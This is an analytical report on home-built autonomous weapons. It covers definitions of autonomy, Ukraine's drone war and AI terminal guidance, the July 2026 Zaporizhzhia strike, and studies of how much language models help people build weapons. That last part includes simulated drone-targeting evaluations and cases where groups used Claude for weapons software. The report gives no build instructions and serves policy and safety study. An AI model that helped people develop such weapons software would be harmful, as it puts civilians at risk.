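# Garage-Scale Autonomous Weapons: Open AI Models, Commercial Drones and the Means of Control

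## Drones, autonomy and open models: what the terms mean

A garage-scale autonomous weapon is a weapon that one person or a small group could build from consumer goods and public software, without a state sponsor, and that would find and attack targets on its own. The builder would usually start with a commercial drone, an uncrewed aircraft (or a kit for one) that shops sell openly to hobbyists, photographers, farmers and firms. The other main component is software that recognises objects in camera images, much like the software that counts cattle from the air or reads number plates at a car park. Both the drone and the software are dual-use, meaning they have ordinary civilian uses as well as harmful ones.

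Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, mostly as something armies might buy. Privately owned drones were a separate concern for airports, prisons and police forces, and officers could usually look for a pilot. A commercial drone with its own recognition software combines the two concerns. It is hard to judge from headlines how far it does so, because "AI drone" can mean a camera drone that follows a cyclist, a munition that stays on course to a tank its operator chose, or a machine that chooses the tank itself.

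### Who picks the target

In the most familiar arrangement, a person flies the drone for the whole flight. Wedding photographers do this, as do pilots of first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small, fast aircraft whose pilots see through the onboard camera. An armed FPV drone is a weapon, but the pilot still makes every choice in the attack. It needs a practised pilot and usually a radio link that an opponent can jam or trace.

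In terminal guidance, or last-mile autonomy, a person chooses the target and software steers the drone through the last stretch of flight. The Switchblade 600 is an American loitering munition, a small armed aircraft that waits in the air until its operator finds a target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) reports that earlier versions could keep pursuing a chosen target when the data link failed, though people still did most of the flying and handed over control only for the final dive. Civilian drones could do something similar by 2022. In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) described commercial models that flew through dense obstacles and locked onto particular people.

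An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The idea is older than modern AI. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s. The person who launches a Harpy knows what type of target it will hit but does not choose the specific radar. A recent example is the Russian V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous after Russia deployed it in February 2025. It reportedly uses AI to perceive, select and attack targets without an operator.

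Military writers often describe these differences in terms of a decision "loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes a human as "in the loop" when a person selects the target, "on the loop" when the weapon selects targets but a person can watch and halt it, and "out of the loop" when no person needs to select targets or watch the weapon.

One machine can operate at more than one of these levels. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision on each target. Just Security concluded that autonomy depends partly on what a military chooses to permit. Armies enforce that choice through doctrine and training, which a lone builder lacks. Russell warned that software changes alone might convert remotely piloted weapons to autonomous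 ones.

### Two definitions and a scattered tank formation

Debates about autonomous weapons often start from the definition in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs American forces. It defines an autonomous weapon system as any weapon that, after someone activates it, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that "human" had been removed, but the change makes little difference because the glossary defines an operator as a person. The wording may change again because a White House memorandum in 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

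The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the ICRC defines a weapon as autonomous if, after a person activates it, information from its sensors triggers the use of force based on a generalised "target profile". The profile could be, for example, the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The ICRC (2026) adds that the user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where.

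Neither definition requires AI. The ICRC counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, along with the rapid-firing guns that ships use against incoming missiles. The American directive excludes mines from its scope. The two bodies agree on terminal guidance. The ICRC says that "locking on" to a target that a person has already defined does not make a weapon autonomous, and the Department of Defense classes such weapons as semi-autonomous.

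When a person picks a group instead of a single object, it can be unclear whether the person or the weapon selected the target. The American category of semi-autonomous weapons covers those that attack a "specific target group" an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A whole class of target, such as one model of tank, is too broad. In a hypothetical case published by Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones at a tank formation that its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for tanks, the commander may no longer have selected the targets.

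Under the American wording, the weapon is arguably either autonomous or semi-autonomous. Under the ICRC's, it looks autonomous from the start, because each drone strikes whatever fits the profile of a tank and nobody chose the tank it hits. The Pentagon requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. The same question would arise if an insurgent launched a converted drone at a convoy seen earlier that day, so two analysts counting "autonomous" attacks by armed groups could reach different totals in good faith.

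Both texts are mainly about armies. The Pentagon requires realistic testing, trained operators and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it treats the conversion of an existing weapon to autonomous operation as a reason for fresh review. A garage builder would be doing this kind of conversion without any review. The ICRC notes that militaries today mostly use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians and under live supervision. Its 2025 paper applies the laws of war to people who fight for armed groups as well as for states, but expressly leaves out the risks of proliferation and of misuse outside armed conflict.

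### Perception models, language models and open weights

Recognition software on a drone and a chatbot on a laptop are both AI, but they would serve quite different purposes in making a weapon.

A perception model is a small AI model that recognises objects in images and can run on a cheap onboard computer. It labels the objects in a camera frame, such as cars and people, and gives their positions, which could let a drone pick its own target. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) reported in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that during the 2010s the best systems on a standard image-recognition test went from about 70 per cent correct to 98 per cent in roughly five years, compared with 95 per cent for humans. They added that the ability to recognise a face and to navigate through space could be used in autonomous weapons. However, a high score on a set of photographs is far from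 reliable recognition through a shaking camera in bad light, and the label "person" does not show whether someone is a soldier.

A language model works with text. It answers questions, explains documents and writes computer code, so someone making a home-made weapon would use it while designing and building, well before any flight. A drone can therefore be fully autonomous without a language model, and a language model might help somebody build a drone that a human flies throughout. The relevant measure for a language model is uplift, which is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other means that person has, such as manuals, forums or a knowledgeable friend.

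Public argument tends to treat the two as the same thing. When the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed in February 2026 over fully autonomous weapons and other issues, the product in dispute was Claude, a language model. Some defence contractors also want AI agents to plan and carry out whole sequences of military actions, and Just Security could not tell which of the Pentagon's categories that would fall under.

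An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Stricter definitions of "open-source" also require the training code and information about the data. Perception models are normally open, and researchers and companies have published them for years for uses such as farming, road safety and factory inspection. A perception model can run on the drone itself, so it needs no internet connection and no company sees the images it processes. It also usually has no safeguards to remove, because a model that labels vehicles does so for any user.

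Openness changes more with language models. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse requests, keep records and close a user's account. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer keep records of how people use their copies, close their accounts or recall existing copies. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but anyone with a copy can modify it. The largest of these models need far more computing power than a drone could carry, but that matters little when people use them for advice on the ground.

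### Four kinds of actor

"Garage-scale" describes what one person or a small group can do with consumer goods and public software, without a state sponsor. Commentators apply the idea loosely to anyone who is not a government, from a lone teenager to an insurgent army with its own workshops.

| Actor | What it can draw on | What holds it back | Garage-scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone individual | Savings, spare time, shop goods, public software | One person must supply or borrow every skill, and nobody checks the work | Yes |
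| Small cell | A few people who share money and divide the work | Each new member or message is another chance of discovery | Yes |
| Organised armed group or cartel | Regular income, paid specialists, workshops, often territory to practise in | Rivals and intelligence services already watch it | Only in part: the drones may come from the same shops, but the organisation behind them does not fit in a garage |
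| Group supplied by a state | Training, military components or finished weapons | It depends on what the sponsor will hand over | No |

Evidence about one of these actors does not automatically apply to another. A cartel that regularly drops explosives from drones has shown that people can buy and adapt the aircraft, but not that someone working alone could do so without the money, the pilots or a place to fail repeatedly unseen. Likewise, the arrest of a clumsy lone plotter is weak evidence of what a cartel can do. Ukraine's armed forces are even less comparable, because a state at war supports even their cheapest drones.

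The examples in Russell's 2022 article need sorting this way. They include an attack on Russian bases in Syria with 13 drones, an attempt to assassinate Iraq's prime minister, and a newspaper report that Iran's Quds Force had trained militants to modify commercial drones. The Quds Force training belongs in the bottom row of the table, and none of the three examples shows what an untrained person could do alone.

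One much-cited episode is hard to classify. A 2021 UN report described the use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a factory-made Turkish drone, against convoys and retreating fighters with no data link to an operator. Some analysts interpreted this as a fully autonomous attack, but the manufacturer, STM, disputes that. Russell describes the recipients of the drones as non-state actors, while Just Security attributes their use to the Libyan government.

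### The warnings of 2017 to 2022

The idea reached a wide public in November 2017, when Russell and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, released the short fictional film *Slaughterbots* during UN talks on autonomous weapons. In it, a salesman shows off palm-sized drones that recognise faces and carry a small explosive charge, and attackers then use them to kill politicians and students. The film was made to win support for a treaty among states, but nobody in it can identify the attackers.

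Brundage and colleagues published their report three months later, after a workshop in Oxford with specialists in AI, drones, cybersecurity and counter-terrorism. They argued mainly that where AI does work that used to take human labour and expertise, attacks become cheaper, and more people can carry them out, more often and against more targets. Their leading example of a physical threat was non-state actors arming consumer drones. They also expected attacks that no team of pilots could direct by hand, such as "a swarm of thousands of micro-drones". They considered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, and cautioned that much of robotics had advanced far less than image recognition.

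Russell, who had campaigned for a ban for years, excludes remotely piloted aircraft from the argument of *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022). The article on non-state use of arms, published that May, discusses converted civilian drones. It argues that once somebody adapts tracking software for killing, the code will spread worldwide and nobody will be able to stop it. It concludes that controls must apply to the physical machines, through measures such as checks on buyers and limits built into the drones.

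Russell thought a handful of home-made autonomous weapons would differ little from a handful of piloted ones, which armed groups could already use. Either might raise the deaths in a single atrocity from tens to hundreds. Assassination was the exception, since defenders cannot jam or trace a drone that has no radio link. The real danger, in his view, was that a small group with only enough pilots to fly a few drones at once could launch a great many autonomous ones. He projected casualties in the tens of thousands and eventually the millions, but gave no calculation. The projection relied on future chips that would fit the AI into devices a few centimetres wide, whereas in 2022 the necessary computing and power still required a quadcopter about 50 centimetres across.

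The argument holds for pilots, since autonomy removes the need for them, but a group that wants thousands of weapons must still pay for the weapons, assemble them and find explosives for each one. Russell expected intelligence services to be able to spot people stockpiling components or setting up assembly lines. An operation of that size would also be too large for a garage, and organised groups and state-backed actors are best placed to attempt it.

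## How drones and onboard AI developed in the war in Ukraine

Most public evidence about cheap armed drones, and about putting recognition software on them, comes from the war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The war shows which parts of the problem consumer technology has already solved and which still require an army, although armies are a poor guide to what a small group could do alone.

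### From camera drones to the war's main weapon

Ukrainian units began with drones that anyone could buy. The best known is the Mavic, a small camera drone from the Chinese company DJI, which soldiers fly to find enemy positions. Ukrainian operators call it the "iPhone of drones" because it steadies itself and automates much of the flying, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. First-person-view (FPV) drones are much harder to fly, but Ukrainian workshops could build and alter them, whereas nobody in Ukraine had any say in how DJI developed the Mavic.

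FPV drones became a mass weapon in 2023, when Ukraine was short of artillery shells. Ukrainian firms built more than 1.5 million of them in 2024, out of about 2 million drones of all types. By January 2026 more than 160 companies had the capacity to make over 8 million a year, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). Ukraine probably uses fewer than that. Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian news site, estimated that Russia launched 301,000 FPV drones in June 2026 and that Ukraine launched 50 per cent more, which is about 450,000, or 5.4 million a year at that rate.

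In January 2026 the council attributed 60 per cent of Russian army losses to FPV drones alone, which would mean that they cause more of these losses than all other weapons combined. In the same month the office of the President of Ukraine (2026) said that drones of all types were destroying more than 80 per cent of targets. By June the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, put their share of Russian losses above 90 per cent (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukrainian drones have struck over 800,000 Russian assets in 2026 so far*, 2026). These percentages do not show a clear trend because they count different things, and all of them come from the Ukrainian side.

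*Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists about 105,800 verified drone strikes in January and 200,218 in June. Soldiers killed or seriously wounded account for about 193,500, or roughly a fifth, of the million or so strikes between January and mid-July. The rest include strikes on vehicles, motorcycles, command posts, radio equipment and other drones. Units earn points for each verified strike and can spend them on new equipment, which gives them a strong reason to film and report every hit.

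Russia uses the same kinds of aircraft, and its pilots have hunted civilians with them. Human Rights Watch documented quadcopter attacks on people cycling, walking and riding buses in the city of Kherson. The pilots did not need AI for these attacks. The city council counted at least 30 civilians killed and 483 injured by drones there between May and mid-December 2024.

### Jamming and the last stretch of flight

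An ordinary FPV drone depends on a radio link that carries the pilot's commands to the drone and its video back. A jammer drowns out these signals by broadcasting powerful noise on the same frequencies. Russian units have large jammers that cover wide areas and portable ones that protect a single vehicle or position. The portable ones cut the link during the final approach, when the pilot most needs to see and steer.

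Drones miss for other reasons as well. Operators told CSIS that the signal could lag by two or three seconds, which makes a moving truck hard to hit. Hills and buildings block radio, and Ukraine's own jammers sometimes bring down Ukrainian drones. Pilots are also tired, frightened and often new to the job. The operators estimated that missions with small, low-cost FPV drones typically succeeded only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that even very skilled pilots managed 30 to 50 per cent.

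Terminal guidance deals with several of these problems at once, because the drone keeps flying towards the object its pilot chose even if the signal fails. Bondar found that soldiers could learn to use such features in half an hour to a day. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, written after August 2025, compares terminal guidance to the focus tracking that decent cameras have had for years.

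According to the same article, the AI on these drones has stayed modest because all of it has to run on a computer that a small, expendable aircraft can carry.

According to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, terminal guidance was still unworkable on small, cheap drones in early 2024. Russia had introduced the feature on its Lancet loitering munition and then apparently abandoned it, and the Ukrainian equivalents were still mostly promises. Reports of working Ukrainian systems began to appear that autumn.

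### The CSIS hit rates

Bondar's study is the source of the most often quoted figures about AI on drones. She found that Ukrainian developers retrained free, publicly available perception models on footage from the front. The footage was classified and stayed on government computers, where approved companies trained their models. The companies took away only the finished software, which they encrypted before installing it so that Russia could not easily copy it from a captured drone.

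Bondar reported that drones with this guidance hit their targets about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent without it. If every drone has the same chance *p* of hitting, and one drone's result does not affect the next, the average number needed for one hit is 1/*p*.

| How the drone reaches the target | Hit rate in the CSIS study | Average drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
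| Pilot flies all the way, general figure | 10–20% | 10 to 5 |
| Highly skilled pilot flies all the way | 30–50% | 3.3 to 2 |
| Software flies the last stretch | 70–80% | 1.4 to 1.25 |

Bondar wrote that one or two drones could do what had previously taken eight or nine, which fits a starting hit rate, without guidance, of 11 or 12 per cent. She also wrote that guidance made strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits a starting rate of about 20 per cent. If the starting rate was 10 per cent, the improvement would be seven- or eightfold. Compared with a highly skilled pilot, the improvement is only 1.4 to 2.7 times, so most of the benefit goes to beginners.

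The formula also underestimates how many drones a hit takes in practice, because a jammer that defeats the first drone will probably defeat the second. Suppose half of all targets are well defended and each drone has a 5 per cent chance of hitting them, while the other half are exposed and the chance is 15 per cent. The average hit rate is 10 per cent, but the average number of drones per hit is 13 instead of 10, because the defended targets take so many.

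The hit rates come from Bondar's interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officers, officials and manufacturers, not from a trial. Bondar reported that people from several organisations agreed on the numbers, though some of them sell guidance systems. The study does not give the number of flights behind the percentages, the weather, the strength of the jamming or the mix of targets. "Hit" is also a loose term, since operators expected the drone to land within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a chosen point, and a tank hit in the wrong place may still be able to drive away.

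Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes a guidance module costing about $70, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20 to 80 per cent with the company's products. He called the results preliminary. They may not be independent confirmation of Bondar's figures, because Azhnyuk was among the manufacturers Bondar interviewed.

In all of these cases a person still chose the target, and CSIS concluded that full autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". A much-publicised assault near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024 used dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered the robots remotely.

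Few drones had even terminal guidance at that point. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the total, although Bondar told Breaking Defense that the real number might be much higher. She estimated that the military wanted guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. Breaking Defense calculated that this would bring "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", which is too high if the number of drones stays the same. If 2 million drones each have a 15 per cent chance of hitting their target, 300,000 hit. If half of them improve to 75 per cent, 900,000 hit, three times as many.

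### Doubts from the people building and buying it

Some of the strongest scepticism came from inside the Ukrainian drone industry. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of the guidance firm Sine Engineering, told the Kyiv Independent that the company was not pursuing full autonomy, and that Tesla had spent ten years and huge sums on self-driving cars without making one people could fully trust. Azhnyuk was more hopeful, but thought only one-off demonstrations were feasible and that mass deployment was a different challenge. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in August 2025 that AI was in use almost everywhere and that users had to allow for its mistakes.

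The article also describes a demonstration in western Ukraine in which a cheap strike drone had to find a parked car using pictures taken by a reconnaissance aircraft. Light rain blurred the drone's camera, and it wandered off course for about 20 minutes before finding the car. A target on a battlefield might have left by then.

Bondar suspected that companies' marketing drove much of the talk about AI. She also said that most Ukrainian footage comes from cheap analogue cameras, and that models trained on it could tell a tank from a human but could not reliably tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian.

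Events in 2026 undercut the newspaper's forecast that full autonomy was likely to stay out of reach. Terminal guidance has also spread. The Kyiv Independent separately reported a Pentagon deal to send Ukraine 33,000 AI guidance kits from Auterion, whose chief executive, Lorenz Meier, said operators would keep the final say over targets. In January 2026 the *New York Times* described both armies using drones that could complete the last seconds of an attack by themselves, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026).

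It is much harder to say how well the guidance now works, because the Ministry of Defence publishes its hits but not its attempts. Dividing the 200,218 strikes in June by Euromaidan Press's estimate of 450,000 FPV drones gives 44 per cent, but this is not a proper hit rate. The strikes include those by larger drones that drop munitions and return to attack again, which inflates the figure, while any unverified hits would lower it. Monthly strikes have doubled since January, which could be due to better guidance, more drones or more soldiers to fly them.

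### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a group of about six Russian Molniya drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Molniyas are small winged aircraft that Russia uses in large numbers. One failed to get round a building near the station, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

Seven weeks later the *New York Times* reported that Ukrainian investigators believed software had chosen the drone's final target. In The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Bondar calls it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. She had told Breaking Defense in March 2025 that "we're very far from killer robots".

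Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the exiled Russian news outlet, gives the investigators' reasons. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the six was transmitting. Inside Molniyas that had struck the city, investigators found Nvidia minicomputers, which are made for robots and computer vision and cost a few hundred dollars. The unencrypted data on the computer they examined contained images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on its planned route, and code that, according to the investigators, showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

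From this they concluded that a person had sent the drones to a particular petrol station and that the software was supposed to pick something there to hit, such as a propane tank. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was its product. The company does not sell it in Russia, but resellers offer it widely.

The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was flying the drones, but they do not show that software chose a target. A drone can also fly to a fixed point entered before launch. The camera, the computer and the terrain images do not show it either, because they may have been used only for navigation. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation published in November 2026 with the Molfar Intelligence Institute, notes that American Tomahawk missiles were already navigating by matching images of the ground in the 1980s.

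The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the code, which the public knows only from Ukrainian officials' description. Reporters saw and photographed the computers in two wrecked drones, but the *New York Times* article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which carries a Norwegian news agency's account, says that the data came from drones that had failed to explode. The lethal drone did explode, so investigators are inferring that it carried the same software as the others. The inference is reasonable because the drones were of the same type and used against the same city, especially as Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July and says that Russia had been testing such drones there since May. But Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in how the world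 sees Russian weapons.

It is also unclear whether the software's choice of target caused the deaths. The drone never reached the tanks that it had supposedly learned to recognise. It crashed into a building that it could not avoid, which could also have happened to an ordinary drone on a fixed course.

Whether the drone was an autonomous weapon depends on the definition, as with the scattered tank formation. If the investigators are right, a person chose the petrol station and the software chose the object within it. The ICRC's definition would cover this, but under the Pentagon's wording the operator had arguably already selected the target by choosing the station. Headlines left out this distinction. In *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, Ruberry (2026) reported that the experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

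### Ukraine's own tests

Ukraine is working towards the same capability. Fedorov told the *New York Times* that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets, and Meduza noted in August that nobody had reported any deaths from them. Fedorov had lost his post as defence minister by the time of the interview but expected the work to continue, according to *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026). In NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*, he describes weapons that attack independently as the next stage of the war, followed by battles between AI-controlled drones.

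An earlier test may have taken place near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. A report that surfaced on 10 June 2026 claimed that Ukrainian drones there had killed Russian soldiers without human oversight after being switched to a "Terminator mode". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the claim as unconfirmed. If the claim is true, Bondar's 2025 finding that the battlefield had no full autonomy was already out of date when she published it. Because such tests are secret, any claim to a "first" is uncertain.

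The main motive for autonomy is a shortage of people. Ukrainians usually put Russia's advantage in manpower at about three to one, and one pilot can fly only one FPV drone at a time. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that full autonomy could multiply Ukraine's FPV forces "by a factor of 100". Even so, the newspaper saw no chance that Ukraine would soon let its long-range drones choose targets, because those drones spend too much time above Russian cities.

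### What spreads from the front and what does not

Anyone can now get some of this technology. The minicomputer in the Russian drones is a civilian product, the guidance module from The Fourth Law costs less than many toys, and the Ukrainian models began as free downloads. Bondar found that developers could train models partly on public material, such as the strike videos that circulate on social media. Perhaps most important, the war has shown that drones with onboard AI work, and cartels and insurgents have been watching.

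Combat data is harder to obtain. Ukraine collected its data over years of drone flights, and volunteers labelled the images to a common standard. A model also needs footage from the right height, camera and part of the front. But a lack of such data would hinder an army more than a terrorist. An army has to find camouflaged tanks without hitting its own soldiers or civilians. Bondar said AI had not solved these problems, but an attacker who does not care who dies does not need to solve them. The Zaporizhzhia drones supposedly looked for propane tanks, which are civilian objects and not hidden.

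The need for engineers and a steady supply of drones is a larger obstacle. Ukraine has more than 160 FPV manufacturers, and its soldiers can lose several drones for every hit because more arrive the next day. At a 10 per cent hit rate, someone with only ten drones would miss with all of them about a third of the time. Terminal guidance improves those odds on the front, but the 70 to 80 per cent hit rates came from products that companies had repeatedly revised with soldiers' help, and a home-made copy would start without that experience.

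Changes in the fighting also keep making old software obsolete. In 2022 a Ukrainian volunteer team trained models on footage from roadside cameras to track Russian columns, CSIS reports. Those models became much less useful once the Russians withdrew from northern Ukraine, and the team had to start again with drone footage. Both sides now change their decoys and camouflage constantly, and developers update their models in response. A small group would have no steady supply of combat results to learn from, and every practice attack would risk attracting the police. It would also usually face much less jamming than a unit at the front, so it would have less need for terminal guidance.

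In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked air bases deep inside Russia with FPV drones it had smuggled into the country by truck. Ukraine said it had used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about half as many aircraft were hit. The drones cost very little compared with the strategic bombers they damaged. But a small group would probably struggle to do the same, because the operation took more than 18 months to prepare and relied on a national intelligence service with agents, money, explosives and a pilot for each drone.

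## What open models do for a small group, and what they leave undone

A small group is likely to be short of the pilots and engineers that Ukraine's forces can draw on. AI could partly make up for each shortage, but with different products used at different times.

### Replacing a pilot and replacing an engineer

Recognition software takes over some of the pilot's work during the flight. In *The ungoverned sky*, a policy brief for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Paterson and Khalil (2026) write that assisted navigation and object recognition reduce the skill an operator needs. The software does not maintain the aircraft, get it within range or detect that the plan has gone wrong.

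A language model used as an assistant takes the place of an engineer or a friend who is good with computers. It helps with most work that consists of reading and writing, which is a large part of engineering but a smaller part of an attack.

Neither kind of model supplies money, explosives, a private place to test things or people who can keep a secret.

### What researchers have measured

Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of whether AI helps people build an armed drone or any other conventional weapon. Such trials exist in other fields. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues at RAND (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, studied how much AI helps people hack and recommended that governments require AI developers to report how much their models help. The evidence on drones comes from harmless robots, simulations and people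 whom AI companies have caught.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) is the closest thing to a robotics trial with human participants. The company randomly split eight of its researchers and engineers, none experienced with robots, into two teams of four. Each team had a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller and then with software the team wrote. Only one team could use Claude, Anthropic's language model. That team completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

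Most of the advantage for the team with Claude came from connecting a laptop to the robot and reading its sensors. Many instructions were available online, but some were wrong, and the team without Claude trusted the wrong ones and abandoned the easiest way to connect until the organisers gave it a hint. Once that team had a video feed, it wrote its control program faster than the team with Claude. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

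The halved time is weak evidence for the size of the effect. The eight participants worked as two teams, so one good programmer could account for much of the difference. They also used Claude every day at work. Anthropic acknowledged that the gap would probably have been smaller among people less familiar with AI, who would need time to learn the tool and would not miss it when working without it.

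The closest measurement for weapons is Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). In this test, language models wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle that the test had already marked, a form of terminal guidance. Each model had twelve launches per trial and could revise its program after every one. Against a brightly coloured parked car, the best model's software hit on 80 per cent of launches and the open-weight model's on 15 per cent. Across all nine settings, with 540 launches each, the rates were 20 per cent and 1.6 per cent. Nearly all of the open-weight model's hits, about nine in total, were against the parked car. No model could consistently hit vehicles that were camouflaged, took evasive action or had decoys around them.

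The gap was narrower on easier tasks. When the task was to drop a simulated weight near a fixed mark, the open-weight model succeeded on 83 per cent of flights and the best models on nearly all. The open-weight model's results collapsed again when the target moved unpredictably in gusty wind, or when the simulation included interference with satellite navigation.

These figures are not comparable with the hit rates from Ukraine, because they include early launches made while the program was unfinished, and a builder would care only about the final version. Someone with internet access, existing software and a human helper would also do better than a model working alone, so Anthropic regards the results as a floor. But the simulated images were simpler than real ones, and a simulated crash does not destroy a drone. As Anthropic states, the test did not measure uplift, because no people took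 part. Anthropic also has an interest in stressing the dangers of open-weight models, because it sells closed models that compete with them.

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports a much larger figure. The London non-profit put almost 2,500 questions to 27 models and judged that about a third of the answers gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. Its staff consider the figure conservative because the test used only single questions in English and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse the organisation had identified. However, they graded written answers, and nobody tried to carry out a task with them.

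*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one trial, 57 novices answered biology problems on a computer, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. In another, 153 novices did practical laboratory work, and AI did not significantly improve the main outcome, though it gave a modest benefit at intermediate stages. The tasks differed, so the trials do not isolate the effect of working by hand. But they fit the view in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, that untrained people often lack skill rather than knowledge. Assembling and flying a drone is far easier to learn than laboratory biology, so the benefit of AI for drones could fall between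 the two results.

### What real users have got out of it

Investigations of real misuse cannot measure uplift either, because nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without AI, but they show who seeks this kind of help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes four groups that used Claude to develop software for weapons. Anthropic found that all four already had access to the hardware and expertise in it.

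One group, based in northern Yemen, used Claude in place of human software engineers on a guided rocket. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Another group, a small team of Russian freelancers, was working on a swarm of FPV drones that could select targets, including people, without human approval. The team had tested its software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards before Anthropic banned its accounts.

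The Russian team is the nearest known case to a garage-scale autonomous weapon with AI help, but it is not a very good example of what an amateur can do. Anthropic concluded that the team's members had ties to a regional university and mixed civilian with military work. They claimed government funding, which Anthropic could not verify. On the other hand, Anthropic could see only its own users and published its most notable cases, so its report would have left out a novice who got nowhere and anyone who used an open-weight model at home.

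Armed groups have used assistants in more ordinary ways. Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two main factions in Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members described asking chatbots to identify captured equipment, troubleshoot weapons and review failed attacks. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* adds that fighters asked about explosives delivered by drone. One former fighter said the group had learned from AI to send 20 men where it had once sent 200 and lost 60.

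The interviewees believed that AI had helped, but Juelich did not measure by how much and did not claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. A competent officer could also have advised sending fewer men. Both factions had set up specialist AI units, and outside jihadist contacts had trained selected commanders to use the tools. Ordinary fighters generally had to pass their questions to commanders or to those units. Juelich told AFP that adoption had been "much faster, more extensive and more systematic than we thought", according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. These findings are strong evidence that terrorists want technical advice from AI, but weaker evidence about lone individuals, who have no trainers or specialist units.

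### Fishman's argument

The best-known case for expecting home-made autonomous weapons soon is by Brian Fishman, who led Facebook's work against terrorist organisations and previously directed research at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, argues that discussion of AI and terrorism concentrates too much on biological weapons and other catastrophes, and too little on simple attacks with increasingly autonomous weapons. Fishman wrote most of the essay in late 2024 and published it in March 2026. Fishman discloses having co-founded Cinder, which sells safety systems to AI developers, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The essay recommends that companies hosting open models build teams to track abuse, a market in which Cinder would presumably like to compete.

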